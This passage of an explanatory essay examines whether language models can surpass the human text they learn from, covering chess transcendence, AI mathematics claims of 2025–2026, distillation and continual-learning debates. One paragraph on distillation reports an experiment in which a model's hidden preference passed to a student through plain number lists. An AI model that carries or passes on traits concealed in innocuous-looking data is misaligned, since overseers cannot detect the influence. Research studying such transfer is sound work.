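In the last row, players who make a popular mistake keep outvoting those who know better, so the model does much worse than any of them. Silver's flat-Earth model would have the same problem.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model scoring higher than the best of the people it learned from. The paper proves that a model can't do this at a temperature of 1 if it has learned the mixture of their moves perfectly and everyone contributes equally in every position, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, a model can do it even after learning from only one person. If a player knows the right move but sometimes moves at random, a copy that always plays the most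 likely move will be better than the player.

To test this, the researchers trained small transformers, with 50 million weights, on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data gave the moves and results as text, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both played at a rating of about 1500. A player with that rating should score about 95% against one rated 1000. But 1500 is also the rating Lichess gives new accounts, so these models were strong only compared with the players whose games they were trained on.

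Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. We would expect this if the model was avoiding blunders at critical moments.

The third model did no better than its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training games were less varied, since players' choices differed less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who blunders at random, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Voting doesn't help if nobody in the group understands a position. They could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. They also say that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions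 human experts couldn't.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also do better than any of its sources when they specialise in different subjects. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal answers in the training text and the doctor wrote 80% of the medical ones, a model that reproduces this mixture of answers scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, without lowering the temperature. If the shares were reversed, so that each wrote 80% of the answers in the other's subject, the model would score 58%.

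Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with invented facts about invented people and places, which no model could have already seen. They trained models on text from simulated experts, each with its own partly mistaken set of facts. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. A model could also learn nearly all the facts from specialists who each knew as little as 1% of them, provided there were enough specialists and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

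Questions that none of the model's sources could answer were harder. Suppose one expert knows that Mira was born in Tolland and another knows that the capital of Tolland is Vesk. To name the capital of Mira's native country, the model has to combine the two facts. A Llama model with a billion weights got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common kind of answer. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60%. So a model that has stored both facts may still fail to connect them unless it writes out its reasoning.

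Connections like this have led to discoveries. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Almost nobody had read both groups of papers. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support.

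Patel asked Amodei in 2023 why language models, which had memorised so much, hadn't made discoveries of this kind. The experiments by Abreu and colleagues suggest part of the answer, since the models of 2023 did little reasoning before they replied. But the researchers deliberately leave out what they call skill discovery, which means gaining an ability that none of the sources had and that doesn't come from combining their abilities.

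### From finding proofs to producing them

Mathematics offers the clearest test of whether a model has found something new, because experts keep lists of unsolved problems and can check a proof. But a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and found published solutions that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

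Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, did find new results. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions are changed further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems and reported improving on the best known answer in about a fifth of them. When the researchers removed the evolutionary search, the results got worse. The language models supplied plausible changes, but the improvements came from testing many of them and keeping those that scored well.

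In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős thought that among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model showed that it grows faster than that. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who praised the model's "ingenious ideas". Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, said he had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the work has already led to further developments in both fields.

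That August announcement presented ten more results. According to Scientific American, experts soon found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The two results may still be correct and valuable, but they look more like the combining of sources described above than like entirely new discoveries. Human mathematicians also do much of their work by combining sources.

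Models have also become very good at difficult problems whose answers people already know. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems, was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. A model can therefore match specialists across many fields, which no single mathematician could do. The result doesn't show that the model can go beyond what the specialists know, because the people who wrote the problems had already solved them.

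### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. A month earlier, the model that produced most of them had produced a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the earlier effort used many agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, whereas nearly all the new results came from one agent answering one prompt.

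*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims full solutions to about 234 of them, or 6%, and progress on perhaps another 3%. This is still an extraordinary number of results. But OpenAI hasn't published the problems on which the model failed, so nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of mathematics the model does badly.

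About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A Lean proof almost rules out a mistake in the reasoning, but it proves only the statement as written in Lean. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers in Lean, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

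Mathematicians found errors within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on its construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

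The English argument published with a correct Lean proof can also differ from it. On the day of the release, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that this had happened with Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one the paper describes. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

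OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in as little space as possible. It also published a disproof of a long-trusted assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Finally, it said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but it gave that 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists, who released it about a month later. Peter Woit, a critic of the announcement, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the committee mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in English. He rejects the claim some have made that the work solves half of the prize problem.

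It is no longer plausible that a model that starts with human text can never find a proof people lacked, even if many of the unchecked results turn out to be wrong. A hundred formally checked solutions would be enough to show this, as long as the formal statements express the original problems correctly.

### What the proofs show about text prediction

The proofs are much weaker evidence that text prediction alone can go beyond its sources. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens. If a finished paper has 25,000 tokens, the model produced 40 to 800 times as many. That gave it enough tokens to try an approach, find the flaw and start again, which developers teach models to do with RL.

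A fair test would give the model the same problems and the same number of attempts before and after RL. Pass@k comparisons on small models often show that RL makes existing abilities more reliable, so the base model might already produce some of these proofs once in a very large number of attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without access to the model, and the company published summaries of the reasoning behind only ten results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland considers the claim that one agent solved each problem from one prompt to be unverified until others can repeat it.

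A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, without much understanding of the problem. But only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, which a program can't do just by checking cases, since there are usually infinitely many. The model must have made good guesses about which steps to try, and many of those guesses most likely came from pretraining on mathematical writing.

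### Unfamiliar games and an enzyme

Some progress outside mathematics is hard to explain by better knowledge of human writing. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software in September. The stock of human text hardly changed in those six months, so larger models, RL on similar tasks and better software around the model are more likely causes.

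Astra's 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning also shows how much its performance depends on keeping track of what it has already tried. But ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can match people, who can solve all the test's environments. A high score shows that a system can learn something no text has taught it, at least within one session, but not that it can learn something nobody knows.

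A case from biology is more doubtful. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be partly true, because a model can make a useful connection in data that people have given it. But if the group had already recognised what was new about the system, Claude's contribution was closer to an assistant's. Unlike a proof, a discovery in biology doesn't show which steps the model took and which it was given.

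### Models that do AI research

It would be especially important for models to go beyond their sources in AI research, because better models could then help build their successors. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

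OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found little improvement between recent models.

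Kirgis and colleagues tested agents independently of the companies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged both results and rejected them. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be especially critical of work on their own subject. Still, the test measured whether the finished work was worth publishing, which the share of merged code does not.

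Faster engineering speeds up research by a smaller factor. If engineering takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 46% as long as before, so research goes only about twice as fast. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found a similar pattern in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

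These figures fit the middle view better than the claim that prediction is enough. Code has tests, so developers can train models on it with RL, and coding is the part of research where models have improved most clearly. Nobody has an automatic test for whether a research question is worth asking or whether an odd result is important.

### Answers without new concepts?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that language models are more like excellent students, who answer questions well, than great scientists, who ask questions nobody else has thought of. A text predictor tends to produce what is likely given everything people have written, while Wolf thinks a scientist looks for something that seems unlikely but turns out to be true.

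The chess experiments show why he might be right about prediction. A low temperature makes a model better than its teachers by discarding unusual moves, which include brilliant moves that one player in a hundred would find as well as blunders. With a checker, a developer can recover the brilliant moves. Such a move will probably appear at least once in a few hundred attempts at the normal temperature, and the checker can then pick it out. RL can make such moves more common. Wolf's objection therefore applies mainly to models without a reliable check, and to ideas so unlikely that no practical number of attempts would produce them.

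Others say that models lack abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for reasoning from a puzzling fact to a possible explanation. Erik Larson argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that nobody knows how to program this kind of inference and that more data won't supply it. The claim that models lack abduction is too broad for today's models. Coding agents routinely use it, for example when they read an error message, infer that a file may be missing and look for it.

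The history of astronomy suggests a better version of the claim. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing another planet, and soon found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, so they proposed a planet near the Sun, but there wasn't one. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with curved spacetime, a concept the astronomers hadn't been using. A model might be good at proposing new planets but unable to come up with curved spacetime.

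By that standard, a proof of a famous conjecture is ambiguous evidence, because people posed the question. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. Woit makes a similar complaint about the Yang–Mills manuscript, in which he sees few of the new ideas he thinks the subject needs.

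But a proof may need a new idea even when the question is old. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had obtained the October result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have earned an instant Fields Medal. That medal isn't usually awarded for routine combinations of known methods.

Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had also come up with some of the problems in the release, Infobae reports. They doubted that anybody at OpenAI had thought of these problems, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If they are right, the model did part of what Wolf thought models couldn't do, although a computer can generate thousands of questions and the hard part is finding the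 few that matter.

Many of the manuscripts are so badly written that it is hard to tell whether the proofs contain new concepts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't make sense of it. A proof can be correct without anyone understanding why it works, but a new concept is useful to mathematicians only once they understand it well enough to apply it to other problems. By late November, they had had the October papers for less than two months.

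## What distillation passes on

In distillation, one network (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student may pick up only the teacher's answers, much as many of OpenAI's October proofs gave mathematicians a result without an idea they could use elsewhere. Or it may learn to handle new questions the way the teacher would. Researchers disagree most about whether it can also pick up an ability to keep learning, which people have and today's language models mostly lack.

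### The information in wrong answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted small networks to do the work of large ones with less computation, and they noticed that the probabilities a large network assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, given a photograph of a BMW, a network might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot", a difference that the label "BMW" doesn't capture.

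The network first calculates a score z for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum covers all the classes. T is the temperature. Lowering it almost to zero made the chess models play their most likely move, but Hinton and his colleagues raised it. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot.

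| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 32.4% | 24.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the truck and the carrot have so little probability that they hardly affect the student's penalty. At 4, the student has to get their order right to keep that penalty low. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, usually with a small extra penalty for missing the correct label, then runs at 1 in normal use.

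Hinton and colleagues tried distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Only the large network had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, so the smaller one had picked up some of the large one's way of generalising.

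In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and most of its errors occurred because its starting score for that class was far too low. When they raised that score, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s, though this result is slightly inflated because they chose the adjustment using the test images. The student had learned roughly what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

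A student can also pick up things that no reader would find in its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone, which raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so this kind of transfer depends on the student already being very similar to the teacher.

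### Style without competence

Someone who copies a commercial model usually gets its text but not its probabilities. In early 2023 the text seemed to be enough, because small open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers looked almost as good as ChatGPT. To test that impression, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

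Tests with known answers gave very different results. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before it imitated ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators didn't improve at coding or general knowledge either. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

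Copying worked better on a narrow task. After training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the factual test, the same model scored 27. So few examples are unlikely to have contained most of the test's answers, so they probably taught the model to retrieve facts it had already stored. Gudibande and colleagues likewise think that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that light fine-tuning helps bring it out. They warn that training a weak model on answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus, so the experiment is weak evidence about large-scale distillation.

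### Search in a single pass

Chess shows how much a student model can absorb from enough examples. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. Stockfish finds these by searching ahead, but the transformer had to produce each one in a single pass through its layers.

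The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it must have learned a way of judging new positions. It was weaker against other programs. In the study's own tournament it was 412 rating points below Stockfish, a gap at which the weaker player scores about 9% of the points.

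The transformer also had some trouble finishing games. When several moves were winning, it might give them all the highest evaluation, and it could then drift between plans without ever delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. The transformer had learned to copy the results of Stockfish's search, but it had no plan to follow from one move to the next.

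The student's performance also depends on what the teacher provides. A smaller version solved 83% of the puzzles when trained on Stockfish's evaluations of all the moves, but only 66% when trained on Stockfish's best move alone. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves to evaluate and only one best move.

This skill carries over to new positions, so distillation can pass on more than answers. But the frozen transformer won't get stronger by playing. AlphaGo Zero also distilled a search into a network, but it then used the better network to search again, whereas the transformer was distilled only once.

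### Distilling written reasoning

A language model can work for longer on a hard problem by writing out its reasoning, and a student can train on that text. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned smaller models, without RL, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek-AI trained directly with RL scored 47.0%.

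Yue and colleagues found that RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. They also tested a distilled model, which solved more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts at each one. The distilled model had apparently learned methods from its teacher that the base model rarely or never used.

In 2025, Dacheng Li and colleagues tested which part of the teacher's reasoning mattered. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 17,000 long solutions, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only about three points. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it far more. The student seems to have learned how to organise an attempt, for example when to check a result or go back and try something else.

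That is almost the reverse of the 2023 result, in which the imitators learned to copy the style of an answer without learning how to work it out. The newer students had much better base models, and their training text included the reasoning as well as the answers. They may also have known most of the mathematics already. In another 2025 experiment, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains from 1,000 examples, which are too few to teach much mathematics.

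A student trained on a teacher's finished text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which is the weakness Ross and Bagnell found in imitation generally. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) used a version of Ross's remedy, in which the student wrote its own solutions and the teacher supplied probabilities for the next token at each step. This raised an 8-billion-weight model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 74.4%. Using RL instead raised it to 67.6% and took about ten times as much computing time.

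Distillation is also the last stage of training for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, both from 2026. But in all these cases another model already had the skill, and the student still can't learn the next skill by itself.

### Copying something that learns

In his March 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can't pass on the ability to keep learning. His standard examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q-network, which DeepMind introduced in 2013 to learn Atari games by trial and error. Each has a way of choosing the next action and a way of changing itself permanently so that later actions are better. Each can start with almost no skill, discover things nobody has shown it and build on those discoveries.

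He thinks people in AI often mistake this for the much smaller problem of keeping track of information. Notes and longer prompts help with that, but no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and no prompt would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Suppose a transformer trains on a record of a deep Q-network learning the game Breakout over a million steps, and learns to predict its moves. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The original network would keep improving for another ten million moves. Byrnes thinks the copy wouldn't, for these reasons:

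- The deep Q-network improved by changing its weights again and again, with each change building on earlier ones.
- The frozen transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers its layers calculate, and the record of moves in its prompt.
- To carry on as the original would, it would have to use those activations to simulate a different network with a different learning rule, over millions of steps.
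- Training would have to find a transformer that could do this, and he considers that practically impossible.

Solomonoff's ideal learner would succeed, because its search includes the deep Q-network's whole program as a possible explanation. Training a transformer searches only the functions a transformer can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to run the learning algorithm itself, and a system that does this is no longer learning by imitation.

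He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning, as von Oswald and colleagues showed with linear regression. He also thinks a language model can imitate someone who has spent a month studying category theory, because many such people have written things down. But he thinks it can't imitate years of work in a field that doesn't exist yet. In the discussion that followed, he extended the claim to RL, which also leaves a model with frozen weights after training. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

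This is a convincing argument against copying a deep Q-network step by step, but a model only has to end up with the same ability as its teacher. It might need far fewer steps because it has already learned so much. So it matters how much new understanding a model can build up in its prompt.

### A model that has never seen a matrix

Byrnes proposes a test in which a developer trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it. Linear algebra is the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices and what they do to lists of numbers called vectors. The developer then pastes several textbooks on the subject into the prompt and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. The test is whether the model can answer them and take the subject further.

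Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't. The subject's ideas depend on each other, so almost any sentence in the books links one unfamiliar idea to another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, which makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix does to a vector. A person with the same books would need weeks or months, but sentences that had meant nothing to her would become clear because her brain would change as she read, while the model's weights would stay the same.

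Nobody has run this experiment. Researchers have trained some models on nothing but old texts, but this test would also require pasting a whole body of later mathematics into the prompt. Byrnes offers indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, as we would expect if models can use ideas fluently only when training has put those ideas into the weights. Programmers doing something unusual also report that models fall back on familiar methods, as Karpathy found with nanochat. Both observations fit Byrnes's prediction, but companies would want good data even if models could learn very well from prompts.

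### Does writing add depth?

Byrnes's main reason is that a transformer can take only a limited number of steps in a row. Each layer uses what the layers below it have calculated, including their results for earlier tokens, but nothing goes from a higher layer back to a lower one during a pass. A model with 100 layers therefore has about 100 consecutive steps to get from the textbook to its next token. If understanding eigenvectors means first working out matrices, then multiplication, and so on, the model may run out of layers.

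One commenter replied that writing removes this limit. Each token a model writes carries a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer. The model could work out that a matrix is a way of transforming vectors, write that down in simple words and start from there on the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million steps in a row.

Byrnes answered that these notes are just more textbook material. The books probably explain matrices as transformations already, and if that didn't help on the last pass, repeating it won't help on the next one. In his words, the model looks at everything "with fresh eyes" each time. That exaggerates a little, because a transformer stores each layer's results for earlier tokens and reuses them. But the lower layers can't use results computed only in the higher ones, except through the words the model writes.

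The commenter thought RL could teach a model to write notes better than any textbook, with explanations suited to its own lower layers. The model could also learn to notice when an explanation wasn't working and try another. The process might be messy and inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. He agreed that current models are bad at this and doubted that pretraining would teach it.

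The notes might not be enough, because definitions can become very long. Suppose every new idea in a subject combines two from the level below. An idea at the tenth level then takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, familiar terms to spell out, and one at the twentieth takes over a million. People avoid this by practising with an idea until it feels as simple as the ones it came from. A model with fixed weights has to unpack the definitions or follow them back through its notes. It can do this a few at a time and write down the results, but the work gets slower with each level, and one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

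Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle compute anything this way by following instructions it didn't understand. The disagreement is about how practical this is, and results since March 2026 somewhat favour the commenter. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with fixed weights, and it did much better when the software preserved its reasoning. OpenAI's mathematical model wrote very long chains of reasoning that led to new proofs. But each game has only a few new rules, and the proofs mostly used mathematics from the model's training data. Neither result shows that a model can develop many new ideas that build on one another in its prompt.

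The commenter also pointed out that automating AI research may not require this, because the field already has the concepts it needs for many improvements. That could well be right, and if so, Byrnes's limit would matter less for forecasts. But a frozen model still wouldn't be generally intelligent if general intelligence includes learning whole new subjects.

### Algorithm Distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict Byrnes directly. The researchers trained a transformer on records of other agents learning. In one task, an agent has to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. It knows its own position and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal. The researchers had an RL algorithm learn many versions of the task, each with its own goal, and saved 2,000 learning histories, from the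 first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones.

The transformer learned to predict each action from the actions, observations and rewards before it. Its training loss was the usual one for imitation:

loss = −Σ log P(action | history so far)

The history covered several attempts at the task. Because the agents improved over time, the transformer could predict their next actions well only if it predicted some improvement.

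The researchers then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new goals. It explored, found the goal and did better on later attempts. A transformer trained only on records of expert play mostly failed to improve. The method worked well only when the transformer could draw on a history of two to four whole attempts. The transformer trained on histories needed less experience to learn than the original algorithm did, though the algorithm ended up slightly better. On a harder task with a hidden key and a hidden door, the transformer did almost perfectly after training on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements.

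*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* argues that the transformer hadn't really learned to do reinforcement learning. A commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that the transformer copies an earlier attempt if it went well. In the dark room task, an agent can wander until it gets a reward and then go straight back to the same square next time, which requires remembering only one of 81 squares. This is useful learning, but it amounts to identifying which of a set of familiar tasks the agent is facing.

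Laskin and colleagues showed that a transformer trained on only every tenth attempt of an agent's history could learn faster than the agent had. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a student that has seen the finished strategy many times has less to discover. When they gave the transformer a mediocre player's record to start from, it improved on that player until it was nearly perfect, but its training histories had also included that stretch of improvement.

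While discussing a later study of the same kind, Byrnes suggested a better test, which is to cut off the histories before the teacher has finished learning and see whether the student continues past that point. A commenter on his essay reported a small success of this sort. The commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate an algorithm for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and the network kept learning until step 100. That algorithm only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, so it is far easier to copy than a deep Q-network.

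Algorithm Distillation shows that imitation can train a model to improve its policy while its weights stay frozen. It is weak evidence that the improvement can continue beyond what the teachers did, or extend to tasks much more complicated than finding a square.

### Learning to change the weights

Cole Wyeth, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Byrnes that learning in the prompt probably won't be enough. But he says this view has made his predictions about language models worse. He now leans towards thinking that small changes, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model or distilling its own reasoning back into it, would give them continual learning.

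Wyeth also rejects the claim that running a learning algorithm means giving up imitation. He imagines a two-level system in which the outer level learns a rule by imitation, and the inner level uses that rule to update its weights as it works. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if someone had already written down a family of learning algorithms that included the teacher's, because imitation could then pick out the right one. Wyeth agrees that a developer would need a very good continual learning algorithm to begin with.

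This narrows their disagreement considerably. Imitation might improve or choose a learning rule, but something has to change the weights. DeepMind's machine-discovered rule for RL shows that training can find a good way to change them, although DeepMind trained the rule to increase reward rather than to copy a learner.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, applies a similar idea to documents. It builds on a technique called context distillation, in which the teacher and the student are the same model. The teacher answers with a document in its prompt, such as a company's manual, and the student trains to give the same answers without it. If this works, the student has the manual in its weights and users no longer need to paste it in.

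Training a student separately for every document is slow. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers must be trained. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to each large grid of weights. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, two grids of 4,096 by 8 have only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *Doc-to-LoRA* trains a second network to read a document and produce these small grids immediately, without further gradient descent. In one test, the adapted model could find a fact hidden in a text several times longer than would normally fit in its prompt.

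Byrnes liked the idea of context distillation but didn't count it as real continual learning. The method is limited because the student learns to match the outputs the model gives when the document is in its prompt. If the model misinterpreted the linear algebra books, the student would learn the same mistakes.

Repeating the process might overcome this. A model could read the first chapter, store what it understood in its weights and then start the second chapter already familiar with matrices. Each round would build on the previous one, which would address the problem of depth. Byrnes agrees that such a loop would count as a continual learning algorithm, but he doesn't expect language models to develop useful new concepts by distilling themselves. The experiments on model collapse give some reason to doubt that the loop would work, though a proof checker or a set of exercises would improve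 its chances.

### Continual learning by late 2026

Developers could easily keep changing a model's weights after release, but it is hard to do so without damaging what the model has already learned. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. SEAL, the model trained to write its own study notes, had this problem when it was trained on one passage after another.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, describes how developers work around it. They mix old training data with the new, add LoRA weights or let the model search a store of notes. LoRA is good for small updates but would struggle with a large change of skill, which the article compares to turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual with sticky notes.

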